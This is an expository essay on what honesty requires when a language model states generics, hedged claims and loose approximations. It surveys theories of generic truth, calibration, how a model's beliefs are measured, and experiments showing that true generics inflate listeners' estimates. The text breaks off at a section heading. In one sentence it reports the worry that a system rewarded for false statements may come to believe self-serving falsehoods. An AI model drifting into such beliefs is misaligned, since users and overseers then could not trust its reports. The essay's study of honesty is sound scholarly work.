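# What honesty demands of a model asserting generics, hedges and loose generalizations

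## What are generics, hedges and loose generalizations?

Large language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that write replies to users. A great many of their answers are general ("statins reduce heart attacks"), tentative ("it may rain") or rough ("the drive takes three hours"). Research on whether models are honest has often concentrated on claims that are easier to check. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a large test of lying built from checkable propositions, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%), and leaves out matters that are subjective or widely debated. It is fairly clear what would count as a lie about a figure like that. It is much less clear with "statins reduce heart attacks", which is true although most people who take a statin for a year would not have had a heart attack that year anyway. Most of the useful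 distinctions come from philosophers and linguists, who have studied such sentences for decades, mostly without machines in mind.

### Four kinds of sentence

A generic is a sentence that generalizes about a kind without indicating how many of its members have the property, such as "ducks lay eggs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives a simple test: "most ravens are black" answers the question "how many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" does not. Grammar alone can't identify a generic, because "tigers are striped" is one, while "tigers are on the front lawn" has the same form but is about particular tigers. Replacing "tigers" with a broader noun shows the difference. If tigers are on the lawn, then animals are on the lawn, but tigers being striped doesn't imply that animals are striped.

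Frequency words such as "usually", "often", "most" and "rarely" indicate roughly the proportion or rate that a generic omits. Adding one to a generic can change whether the sentence is true. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "books are paperbacks" is false but "books are usually paperbacks" is true.

In a hedged claim, the speaker weakens their commitment with a word or phrase called a hedge, such as "probably" in "it will probably rain" or "I think" in "I think the shop is shut".

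Loose speech is only approximately true, in contexts where the difference does not matter. In *Truth and imprecision*, Armstrong imagines Bea, whose watch shows 3:03, telling Alf that it's three o'clock. Nobody would call her a liar. People also speak loosely when they say that a conference in Evanston, just outside Chicago, is "in Chicago", or that 8,000 people attended a rally when 7,998 did.

One sentence can combine several of these kinds. Someone who says "I think the train usually takes an hour" about a train that takes 58 minutes on most days is using a hedge, a frequency word and a round number.

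### Proportion, confidence and precision

That remark about the train leaves three things open: on how many days the journey takes an hour (proportion), how sure the speaker is (confidence), and how close to sixty minutes counts as an hour (precision). People most easily confuse proportion with confidence. Bacchus (2013), in *Lp*, separates them with two sentences about birds. "The probability that Tweety can fly is 0.75" expresses somebody's degree of belief, since Tweety either can fly or can't. "More than 75% of all birds can fly" is a claim about the world, true or false whatever anyone believes. Bacchus's logic expresses the proportion of birds that fly as

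$$[\mathrm{Fly}(x)\mid \mathrm{Bird}(x)]_x = \frac{[\mathrm{Fly}(x)\wedge \mathrm{Bird}(x)]_x}{[\mathrm{Bird}(x)]_x}$$

which is the share of things that are both birds and fliers, divided by the share of things that are birds. No believer appears anywhere in the formula.

A speaker can assert "birds usually fly" with complete confidence, even though some birds, such as penguins, don't. "This bird probably flies" is about a single bird, and "probably" expresses the speaker's doubt.

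New information can change confidence without changing the proportion. *Probabilistic and Non-Monotonic Inference* (2013) gives the example of a reasoner who knows that almost all birds fly and that no penguins do. The reasoner accepts that Tweety flies after learning that Tweety is a bird, but withdraws that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. "Almost all birds fly" remains true throughout. The example also suggests why people confuse confidence with proportion. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird would naturally use the share of birds that fly to decide how confident to be that Tweety does.

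Ordinary wording often doesn't show whether a speaker is describing variation among cases or admitting ignorance. "This drug may cause drowsiness" can mean that the drug is known to make some patients drowsy, or that researchers don't yet know whether it makes anyone drowsy. The difference matters to a user deciding whether to drive. Some English words help mark it. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) associates words like "sure" and "confident" with uncertainty that comes from a speaker's lack of knowledge, and words like "chance" and "probability" with uncertainty about how a variable process will turn out.

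A speaker can hold a probability firmly or tentatively. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who claims to have weighed all the evidence and says God is exactly 72% likely to exist. Such confidence about a probability suggests to listeners that there is little point in looking further, whereas an unconfident claim gives them reason to consult other sources.

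Precision is separate from both confidence and proportion. Bea knows the time to the minute, is sure of it, and isn't describing a proportion, but she chooses to state the time roughly. Someone who says "I think exactly 7,998 people came" is being precise but is unsure.

### Vagueness and imprecision

A word is vague when there is no sharp boundary to where it applies. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, compares "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting settles whether Mary has 11 siblings but may not settle whether she has many, because "many" does not stand for any particular number. "Tall" means something like "of a height above *t*", with *t* left open, and a man of 180 cm is a borderline case about whom competent speakers can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no amount of inquiry will establish the minimum number of grains in a heap. Frequency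 words such as "often" are vague in the same way. If a drug gives 20 patients in 100 a headache, even a complete record of every patient may not settle whether it "often" causes headaches.

Vague words are still informative. On Égré's account, a listener who learns that someone is tall can't rule out any height for certain, but comes to expect a greater height than before. Learning that the person is taller than 173 cm would let the listener rule out every height below that.

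Imprecision is different, in that "three o'clock" picks out an exact time and Bea does not hold herself to it. Armstrong observes that the puzzle about the rally would remain even if "eight thousand", "people" and "attended" all had perfectly sharp boundaries. A rough test for imprecision is whether adding "exactly" makes sense. "It's exactly three o'clock" makes sense and is wrong at 3:03, whereas "it exactly often causes headaches" makes no sense.

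How close a loose statement must be to the truth depends on what the listener wants to do. At 3:03, "three o'clock" is close enough for someone strolling home, but not for someone whose train left at 3:02. Theorists disagree about whether such remarks are strictly false. In *Pragmatic halos*, Lasersohn (1999) treats them as untrue but near enough to the truth for practical purposes, while Armstrong argues that they are literally true in the contexts where people make them.

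### Lying, misleading and honest error

According to Marsili in *Lying and Insincerity*, most philosophers agree that a liar must explicitly say something she believes to be false. A speaker can mislead without saying anything false. In Marsili's example, a student tells the dean that the professor was sober during yesterday's lecture. The student knows this is true but wants the dean to think that the professor usually drinks before teaching. In an honest error, the speaker believes what she says but is wrong.

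Whether a speaker is sincere therefore depends on what she believes, not on the facts. Someone who asserts something she believes is false is insincere even if it happens to be true, and Marsili cites evidence that ordinary people call this lying.

But belief comes in degrees, which makes the definition harder to apply. Marsili considers George, a political leader who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. George is lying if he is certain that it has none, but the verdict is unclear if he has no idea either way. Marsili proposes that a speaker is insincere when more confident that the statement is false than that it is true, and that the transition between sincerity and insincerity is gradual.

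Marsili's test sets a low bar. A speaker who is 55% sure of something and asserts it flatly is not insincere by this test, but she gives a wrong impression of how sure she is. Besides avoiding lies, one could ask a model to sound as sure of each claim as it is, which researchers call faithful uncertainty.

### Truthfulness, honesty and what a model believes

Evans and colleagues apply the contrast between mind and world to AI systems. A system is truthful if its words match the world, and honest if its words match what it takes to be so:

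$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

A system that never states anything is trivially both honest and truthful, so a developer must also aim for useful answers. A model that learned from an outdated textbook can honestly assert a falsehood. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because an inspector can check it without determining what a machine believes. They also worry that if a developer rewards only honesty in a setting where false statements are rewarded, the system may come to believe the falsehoods that benefit it.

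Judging a model's honesty requires deciding what it believes, and researchers usually do this by looking at its behavior. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nobody is pressing it to lie, if that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. If the answers conflict, they count the model as having no belief on the point.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this idea more strictly. They asked a model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in a given domain, such as patients who might have kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions were good for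 highly capable models, with a ranking score between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were much worse for less capable models.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. When they strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence in one of the models, it answered more often, and when they shifted the activity in the opposite direction, it answered less often.

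None of this settles whether a model believes things as a person does, a question that Smolin and Wilder set aside. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a prompt to role-play. Still, it seems reasonable to say that a capable model believes something if its answers and choices are consistent across different ways of asking, at least within one context. This is a modest sense of "believe", but it is enough to compare what a model believes with what it asserts.

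### Calibration, and the trouble with "assert only what is true"

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 claims it calls 70% likely are correct. The idea is familiar from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a 30% probability occur in the long run.

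Calibration is a property of a whole set of claims, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes it from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user tell which answers to trust. Calibration concerns the model's confidence in a claim, not a proportion stated in the claim. If a model says with certainty that "about 70% of birds in this wood migrate", the claim counts as one made at 100% confidence.

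To measure calibration, a researcher needs a confidence score for each claim and a verdict on whether the claim is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that there is no agreed way to define these for open-ended text. A hedge often provides no score, since "probably" is not a number, and there may be no verdict on whether a generic is correct.

The rule "assert only what is true" is hard for a model to apply to generics and to vague words like "often". People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% of humans are. Philosophers don't agree on what makes a generic true, so a model could know every relevant percentage and still be unable to tell whether the rule permits the sentence. With "often", the difficulty is knowing how frequent something must be for the word to apply. The philosopher Timothy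 Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so even on his view a speaker could not check a borderline case against the rule.

Uptake is what a listener comes to believe on hearing a sentence, and it can go well beyond what the sentence says. A patient who hears "this drug causes headaches" may conclude that most people who take it get one. A rule that forbids only false statements permits the sentence if it is true, even if the patient's conclusion is false.

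Changing the rule to "assert only what you believe" does not help much. A model might believe that 1% of ticks carry Lyme disease, but whether it therefore believes that ticks carry Lyme disease depends on what the second claim means. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators should consider how close a statement is to the truth, particularly a vague one such as "It will happen around 2pm". That works well enough for times, because the error can be measured in minutes, but it is hard to see how to measure how close "ticks carry Lyme disease" is to the truth.

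## When is a generic true?

We can't tell whether a generic is true just by counting how many members of the kind have the property, even though that is the obvious way to check. No single threshold separates true generics from false ones.

### Cases that defeat a count

No minimum prevalence, meaning the share of a kind's members that have a property, separates the generics people accept from those they reject. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although at most half of ducks do, since males don't. They reject "ducks are female", although every duck that lays eggs is female. They also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although very few do, and reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most are, so any minimum low enough to count the first generic as true would also count the second.

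Generics also differ in how many exceptions they tolerate. Pelletier (2009), in *Generics*, observes that a single counterexample would refute "snakes are reptiles", while the thin telephone books of some towns don't refute "telephone books are thick". "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" seems true although few of them do, whereas "prime numbers are odd" seems false although 2 is the only exception among infinitely many primes.

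Even a complete count of instances may not settle whether a generic is true. Pelletier points out that "this machine crushes oranges" can be true because that is what the machine is for, even if somebody destroys it as it leaves the production line and it never crushes one. Conversely, if every child born in Rainbow Lake, Alberta, happened to be left-handed, that would not make "children born in Rainbow Lake are left-handed" true unless something there, perhaps in the water, was causing it.

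### Comparing probabilities

The linguist Ariel Cohen keeps the idea of counting but changes what gets counted. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a generic "Ks are F" can be true in either of two ways:

$$\text{Absolute: } P(F \mid K,\ \mathrm{Alt}(F)) > 0.5$$

$$\text{Relative: } P(F \mid K,\ \mathrm{Alt}(F)) > P(F \mid \mathrm{Alt}(K),\ \mathrm{Alt}(F))$$

Alt(K) stands for the comparable kinds, such as other insects if K is mosquitoes. Alt(F) restricts the count to individuals that have at least one of the properties relevant in context. For "ducks lay eggs", the relevant properties are ways of reproducing, such as laying eggs and bearing live young. Male ducks do neither, so they aren't counted, and most of the remaining ducks lay eggs. For "ducks are female", the relevant properties are being male and being female, so males are counted and only about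 half the ducks are female. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" fails the absolute test but passes the relative one, since mosquitoes are more likely than other insects to carry malaria.

"Canadians are right-handed" is harder for Cohen, because it passes the absolute test easily. Cohen also requires homogeneity, which means that the probabilities must hold in every salient division of the kind. This correctly rules out "bees are sterile", because most bees are sterile workers but queens are not. It doesn't seem to help with Canadians, since right-handers are a majority in every province, age group and sex. Dividing Canadians into left-handers and right-handers would rule the sentence out, but dividing tigers into striped and stripeless ones would then rule out "tigers are striped" too.

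The relative test also accepts generics that seem false. Humans are more likely than other mammals to be autistic, but "humans are autistic" doesn't sound true. The philosopher Bernhard Nickel imagines that the Netherlands has a larger share of world-class sailors than France or Germany, while most Dutch sailors are very poor. "Dutchmen are good sailors" then passes the test but seems false. The test can also be too strict. If fleas began to carry a mosquito-borne virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes do, and then multiplied until they outnumbered all other insects, "mosquitoes carry the virus" would become false on Cohen's account, although people could still catch it from a mosquito.

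There is some experimental evidence against the idea that people silently leave out the males when they judge "Ducks lay eggs." If they did, they should prefer generics about a property that only one sex has to generics about one that a random half of the kind has. Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone found no such preference in 2010, though other researchers have since reported some evidence that people do restrict which members they count.

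### What is normal for the kind

A natural reply to the problem of exceptions is that they are abnormal. A three-legged dog has had an accident or has a birth defect. Nicholas Asher, Michael Morreau and Jeff Pelletier define the truth of generics this way. On their definition, "dogs have four legs" is true if each dog would have four legs were things to go as normally as possible for it with respect to legs.

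This explains why it is reasonable to conclude that Fido the dog has four legs, and to withdraw that conclusion after seeing that Fido has only three, as with Tweety the penguin. The account also explains why "Canadians are right-handed" is false. Nothing has gone wrong with a left-handed Canadian, so right-handedness is merely common among Canadians. The generic about Rainbow Lake is false for a similar reason, since a run of coincidences does not make left-handedness normal there.

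The main difficulty is that the account predicts that "mosquitoes carry malaria" is false, because a mosquito without malaria is a normal mosquito. "Ducks lay eggs" is awkward too, because normal male ducks don't lay eggs. Pelletier and Asher suggested that the sentence is about a subkind, female ducks. But if speakers can freely restrict "ducks" to females, "ducks are female" should also be true, and if they can restrict it to males, so should "ducks don't lay eggs". Asher and Pelletier later revised the account to deal with this.

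Nickel also bases generics on normality, but allows a kind to have several ways of being normal. This helps with his example, "elephants live in Africa and Asia". A majority account has trouble with that sentence because it can't be true both that most elephants live in Africa and that most live in Asia. On Nickel's account, living on either continent can be normal for an elephant. It is less clear how carrying malaria could be one of the normal ways to be a mosquito.

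### Generics as the mind's default

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie starts from psychology instead. Infants generalize about kinds in their first year, well before they can use words like "all" and "most". Leslie proposes that generics express this early, default way of generalizing, and that sentences with "all" or "most" take extra mental work. Several findings fit the proposal. By about 30 months, children understand that generics allow exceptions. Preschoolers often treat sentences with "all" or "most" as generics, and both they and adults tend to remember such sentences as generics but not the reverse. Few languages, if any, have a word that marks a sentence as generic, as one would expect if the default needs no marker.

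On Leslie's view, whether a generic is true depends on what the property is as well as how common it is. Some properties are characteristic of a kind, such as how an animal reproduces. Others are striking, usually because they are dangerous and people would want a warning. For either sort, a few instances can make the generic true, provided the exceptions simply lack the property. Nearly every member of the kind must have an ordinary property, such as the redness of barns, for the generic to be true. Exceptions matter more when they have a rival property.

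This gives the accepted answer in all four main cases. "Ducks lay eggs" is true because laying eggs is characteristic of ducks, and male ducks merely don't do it. "Ducks are female" is false because male ducks have a rival property, being male. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true because carrying malaria is striking, and uninfected mosquitoes merely lack it. "Canadians are right-handed" is false because left-handed Canadians also have a rival property.

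The explanation of the mosquito example is open to doubt, though. Suppose biologists found that a few mosquitoes carry a virus that only gives rabbits a mild cold. They could presumably report just as truly that "mosquitoes carry the virus", even though nothing about it would be striking.

*Reconceptualising the Psychological Theory of Generics* argues that Leslie has described the shortcuts people use to judge generics, rather than what generics mean, because her method takes speakers' judgments at face value. This criticism seems fair. Adults often accept "all ducks lay eggs" despite knowing that male ducks don't, and few philosophers would conclude that the sentence is true. If people can be wrong about that sentence, they can also be wrong about "mosquitoes carry malaria".

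### Context and error

According to the philosopher Rachel Sterken's error theory, sentences like "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" are false, and people accept them because striking properties bias their judgment. One of her arguments is that "mosquitoes carry the virus, but typically they don't" sounds like a contradiction. Mahrad Almotahari replies that this sentence makes sense with a little explanation, whereas a real contradiction stays contradictory whatever one adds to it. A resident of Mississippi might tell a nervous visitor that the local mosquitoes do carry the virus, though typically they don't, and the visitor would understand. Almotahari's reply weakens this argument, but it doesn't show that "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true.

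Sterken also proposes that a generic resembles "I" or "this" because context supplies part of its content. Her example is "cats are black". If parents say this while teaching a child what cats are, it seems to require that all cats be black. It seems to require only that some are if a pupil says it in answer to a teacher who asks what colors cats come in. Context thus settles both which cats count and how many of them must be black.

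The account can accommodate ducks by letting context pick out the females. It can also accommodate "Canadians are right-handed", which Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, treat as false even though most Canadians are right-handed. But the account does little to predict these verdicts, because it leaves open how context sets the requirement. Sterken suggests that the speaker's intention sets it, if a suitably idealized listener could recognize that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "tigers don't have stripes" seems false whatever the speaker intends.

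### Must it be true or false?

All these accounts assume that a generic is either true or false. The philosopher J. L. Austin was suspicious of that assumption. In *How to Do Things with Words*, he considers the statement that France is hexagonal, which may be good enough for a general but not for a geographer. If someone insists on knowing whether it is *really* true, Austin answers that it is a rough description and there is no more to say.

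The same objection applies to generics. More than 60 species of bird are flightless, and there is nothing wrong with an ostrich that can't fly. "Birds fly" is therefore a rough claim, fine for a small child but too crude for a zoologist. A zoologist could, however, assert "flamingos fly" without qualification, because a flamingo that can't fly is injured, immature or otherwise impaired. Labeling both sentences "true, with exceptions" obscures this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to know about birds. Similarly, "sharks attack swimmers" covers many species, few of which are dangerous to people, and naming the species would be more useful than arguing about whether the generic is true.

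The fault in many generics is that they are too coarse for the purpose at hand, and asking whether they are true or false is a poor way to find that out. This is a good reason not to expect one theory to cover every case. But coarseness doesn't explain the original puzzle of why people accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", since the two are about equally coarse as summaries of a population.

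### A rule for acceptability

Psychologists can avoid the question of truth by asking people how acceptable a sentence is. Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, had 360 people rate a selection of 84 generics from −3 ("definitely reject") to +3 ("definitely accept"). Another 96 people rated each sentence for prevalence and cue validity. They rated prevalence from 0 to 100, answering questions such as "Suppose you encounter a duck X. How likely is it that X lays eggs?" Cue validity is how strongly having the property indicates that something belongs to the kind, such as how likely an egg-laying bird is to be a duck, and they rated it from −3 ("very unlikely") to +3 ("very likely").

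Twenty of the sentences placed one category inside another, like "dogs are mammals", and for these prevalence was enough to predict acceptability. For the other 64, which ascribed a feature to a kind, Ryu and colleagues fitted the rule

$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01(P \times C)$$

where A is acceptability, P is prevalence and C is cue validity. Take a property that is rare but distinctive, with P = 10 and C = 2:

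$$A = -1.81 + 0.40 + 2.32 - 0.20 = 0.71$$

A common but undistinctive property, with P = 80 and C = −2, gets almost the same score:

$$A = -1.81 + 3.20 - 2.32 + 1.60 = 0.67$$

A property that is both common and distinctive, with P = 80 and C = 2, does much better:

$$A = -1.81 + 3.20 + 2.32 - 1.60 = 2.11$$

So distinctiveness can make up for rarity. Because of the rule's last term, distinctiveness matters less as a property becomes more common. One extra point of cue validity adds 1.16 to acceptability when prevalence is 0, but only 0.16 when prevalence is 100. These figures are approximate, because the published coefficients are rounded, and the first two examples lie slightly outside the range of the sentences Ryu and colleagues used to fit the rule.

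Applying the rule to the puzzle cases shows where it works:

| Sentence | Prevalence (P) | Cue validity (C) | Rule gives | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks lay eggs | 70.00 | 0.54 | 1.24 | 2.76 |
| Ducks are female | 52.45 | −0.91 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 23.61 | 2.26 | 1.22 | 2.26 |
| Canadians are right-handed | 72.22 | −0.29 | 0.95 | −0.87 |

The rule separates egg-laying from being female and accepts the generic about mosquitoes, but it gets the one about Canadians wrong. Raters found three other generics about people unacceptable, including "teachers are female" and "engineers are male", even though their prevalence was above 60. Ryu and colleagues suggest that exceptions come to mind more easily when a generic is about people, or that raters were reluctant to stereotype.

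Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, calculate that prevalence and cue validity explain 55% of the variation in people's ratings of the 64 sentences. They point to another possible factor, which is whether the property is characteristic of the kind, as Leslie would expect. Right-handedness is common among Canadians but is no part of what it is to be Canadian. (The language models they tested weigh prevalence and cue validity much as people do.)

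The prevalence figures in the table are the raters' beliefs, and some are badly off. The raters put the chance that a mosquito carries malaria at about 24%, far above the real share. A high score therefore shows that people find a sentence acceptable given what they believe, which may be false. Ryu and colleagues agree that acceptability and truth are arguably distinct, but think a theory of what generics mean has to account for how people judge them. Even if they are right, a score of 0.71 doesn't mean a sentence is true, or 71% true.

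### A threshold inferred from context

Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, return to the simple count but let the threshold vary. On their account, a generic is true if the property's prevalence exceeds the threshold, and listeners use what they know about the property to infer what the speaker means. The threshold for "tall" also varies, since a tall person is much shorter than a tall building.

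Before hearing a generic about an unfamiliar animal, a listener already has some idea of how common the property might be. Egg-laying, for example, has a prevalence of zero in many kinds of animal and about 50% in most of the others. Write P(p) for the probability that the listener gives to each possible prevalence p, and θ for the threshold. On hearing the generic, the listener rules out every combination in which p is not above θ:

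$$L(p,\theta \mid \text{generic}) \propto \begin{cases} P(\theta)\,P(p) & \text{if } p > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tessler and Goodman treat all thresholds between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance that the threshold is below p is then simply p, so averaging over thresholds gives

$$L(p \mid \text{generic}) = \frac{p\,P(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

where E[p] is the average prevalence that the listener expects across comparable kinds. High values of p become more likely and zero drops out. This is also how the listener's beliefs would change after seeing one randomly chosen member of the kind that had the property. Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum, in *How many observations is one generic worth?*, describe the model as equivalent to learning from a single teaching example.

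Whether to assert the generic is then a choice for the speaker, who knows the prevalence and wants the listener to get it right. In the model, the only alternative is to say nothing, which leaves the listener with P(p). Dividing one by the other shows how much better the generic does:

$$\frac{L(p \mid \text{generic})}{P(p)} = \frac{p}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

The generic is better than silence exactly when the property is more common in this kind than the listener would expect in an arbitrary one. Suppose the listener thinks that half the members lay eggs in one animal kind in five, and that none do in the others. The average is then 10%. Half of robins lay eggs, which is five times the average, so the speaker should say "robins lay eggs". For "robins are female", the figure for robins and the average are both about 50%, so the listener learns nothing new. Few mosquitoes carry malaria, but the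 average across kinds is far lower, so "mosquitoes carry malaria" is better than silence.

Under the model, "Canadians are right-handed" is uninformative if the listener is comparing Canadians with other nationalities. This is close to people's judgments, since their average rating of −0.87 is a mild rejection. The model does less well with the autism sentence that troubled Cohen. Autism is more common in humans than a listener would expect in other mammals, so "humans are autistic" seems to be acceptable under the model.

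In the model, p is how likely the speaker thinks the next case is to have the property, which may differ from how often past cases had it. Tessler and Goodman use this to explain an example of Cohen's, in which "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" seems false even if all nine US justices happen to have them. Nobody would give the next justice more than a 50% chance of having an even number, and the same goes for members of any other profession.

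To test the model, Tessler and Goodman had about 100 people agree or disagree with 30 generics about animals, and asked another 57 how common the properties were in various animals. Prevalence alone accounted for 51% of the variation in how many people agreed with each sentence, and prevalence and cue validity together accounted for 73%. A version of the model with one fixed threshold accounted for 93%, and the full model accounted for 99.8%. The fixed-threshold version missed finer differences, such as predicting at least as much agreement with "tigers eat people" as with "peacocks have beautiful feathers", when 69% of people agreed with the first and 99% with the second.

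That fit is remarkable, but it was measured on data already used to fit the model. Tessler and Goodman estimated people's background beliefs and their verdicts together, and every sentence was about animals. The result is strong evidence about when people are willing to say such sentences. It shows when the sentences are true only if we accept that a generic has no more definite meaning than "more than some amount".

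### What an honest speaker could assert

A pharmacist knows that a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, ten times the rate for comparable drugs. Can she honestly say "this drug causes liver failure"?

On Cohen's account she can say "this drug causes liver failure", because the drug passes the relative test, provided that the higher rate holds in every salient group of patients. She needs to know about other drugs too. On a normality account she can't say it, since liver failure isn't what normally happens to someone taking the drug. On Leslie's account she can say it even if very few patients get liver failure, because liver failure is striking and the other patients simply don't have it. By the same reasoning, she might not be able to say "this drug causes hiccups" if hiccups were just as common.

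If Sterken's error theory applies here, the sentence is false, even though it sounds natural. A pharmacist who believes it is making an honest error, but one persuaded by Sterken would be asserting something she thinks is false. On Sterken's positive account, she can say it if the context makes clear that she means only some patients. Someone who follows Austin would ask what the sentence is for. It may be accurate enough to justify ordering liver tests, but much too rough for a patient deciding whether to take the drug.

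The rule from Ryu and colleagues gives her no permission either way. At most, it could predict how acceptable people would find the sentence, and a speaker who relied on it would be honest only by luck.

Under Tessler and Goodman's model, the pharmacist should say the sentence rather than stay silent, because one in 10,000 is well above what a listener should expect of an arbitrary drug. But the pharmacist could also give the figure. The recommendation also assumes that the listener knows how rare liver failure is with other drugs. A patient who doesn't know this may greatly overestimate the risk, much as the people studied by Cimpian and colleagues often inferred from a generic that nearly all members of an unfamiliar kind had the property.

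## Can a true generic mislead?

A true generic can mislead a listener about how common something is, as with the pharmacist's patient. It can also suggest the wrong cause. Someone who hears that the people of a certain valley are quarrelsome may assume this is their nature, when the real reason is a long dispute over water. Psychologists have studied both kinds of mistake, though they disagree about how much generics in particular contribute to them.

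### From a few to nearly all

The best-known experiments are by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), which Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) describe in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*. Participants read about invented animals, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Some read a generic such as "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated, on average, that about 95% of lorches have them. Others learned the percentage first (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) and judged whether the generic was true. People called generics true across a wide range of percentages, even at 10% or 30%.

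To compare the groups, Cimpian and colleagues scored each person in the second group by averaging the percentages at which they had answered "true". These scores averaged about 70%, far below the first group's 95%. For sentences with "most", such as "most morseths have silver fur", the two groups' figures were almost identical, at about 77% and 78%.

The 70% is an average of the prevalence levels at which people accepted the generic, not the minimum share they require. Someone who accepts a generic at all five levels scores 50, the average of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Someone who accepts it only at 90% scores 90. A group average of 70 could therefore come from people who all want at least half of lorches to have purple feathers, or from an even split between people who accept the generic at every level and people who accept it only at 90%. The experiment shows that some people accept a generic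 at a very low prevalence, but not that most people do.

Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults, added a 100% level, and found the gap again. They then asked another 213 people about invented groups of humans as well as animals, because people often express stereotypes as generics. The gap was about as large for humans, which is surprising because people expect humans to vary more. When participants in a separate check learned that three members of a group had some property, they extended it to the rest less readily if the group was human. Hearing a generic seems to have overridden that caution.

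Why do listeners jump to 95%? Tessler and Goodman's model, in which a listener infers the threshold from background knowledge, gives a partial answer. A listener who began with no idea how common the property was, and treated every prevalence from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would expect an average prevalence of 1/2 beforehand. After hearing the generic, the listener's average estimate would be

$$\int_0^1 p \cdot \frac{p}{1/2}\, dp = \frac{2}{3}$$

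or about 67%. To reach 95%, the listener must already think that purple feathers are the kind of thing that nearly all members of a species share or none do, which is sensible for an animal's color. By the same reasoning, "robins lay eggs" should mislead nobody who knows that only females lay them. The results on human groups are awkward for this explanation, however. If listeners expect humans to vary more, a generic about humans should lead them to a lower estimate, and Cella and colleagues argued that an equal gap for humans and animals would mean the model needed updating.

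In *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal favor a simpler explanation, that listeners think of the situations in which people typically use a sentence, not the minimal situation that would make it true. Someone whose roommate asks for "some apples, lemons and cookies" and who brings home one of each has literally met the request but badly misjudged what the roommate wanted.

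Passing a claim on can inflate it. Imagine a naturalist who finds that 30% of lorches have purple feathers, considers the generic "lorches have purple feathers" true, and reports it. Her listener infers that about 95% of them do. If he repeats her sentence, the next person will infer the same, so the estimate doesn't keep climbing, but only the naturalist can now correct it. He may also put his belief into his own words and say that almost all lorches have purple feathers, which would be false even though nobody in the chain has lied.

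### Are generics special?

The story of the naturalist works only if she would choose the generic at 30% and if a different wording would have done better. Reuter and colleagues question the second assumption. They point out that the scoring used in 2010 would give "at least one lorch has purple feathers" a score of about 50, because people would accept it at every level, even though a single purple lorch makes it true. The scoring hides a gap in the same way for "most", which is true just above 50%, because the lowest level above 50% in the experiment was 70%.

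They therefore asked people directly for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true, and asked others what percentage the sentence implied. Among 114 participants, the implied figure was about ten percentage points higher than the minimum for "some", "most", "usually" and "typically". For generics, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. A second experiment, with 104 participants and dangerous properties such as "deadly red feathers", found a clear gap for all five wordings. So replacing a generic with "usually" would not stop listeners from inferring more than the minimum.

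The two methods give different results for generics. People who were asked to name a minimum percentage set a higher one for generics than for "most", yet some participants in the 2010 study accepted a generic at 10%. Perhaps people are stricter when stating a rule than when applying it. Neither task let people choose their own words.

The same team later ran experiments in which people did choose what to say, and *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, summarizes the results. When speakers were trying to help the listener, they tended to pick the sentence whose likely interpretation best matched the true figure. If 52% of lorches have blue feathers, "most lorches have blue feathers" is true, but "roughly half" is a better choice. When their goals conflicted with the listener's, speakers systematically picked sentences that would give an exaggerated impression,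 if the exaggeration served their purposes.

This makes the naturalist's report look less likely, provided she wants to inform people and can predict how they will understand her. The risk is greater when a speaker has something to gain or misjudges her audience. Scientists writing for the public could easily misjudge theirs.

### Laypeople, scientists and two models

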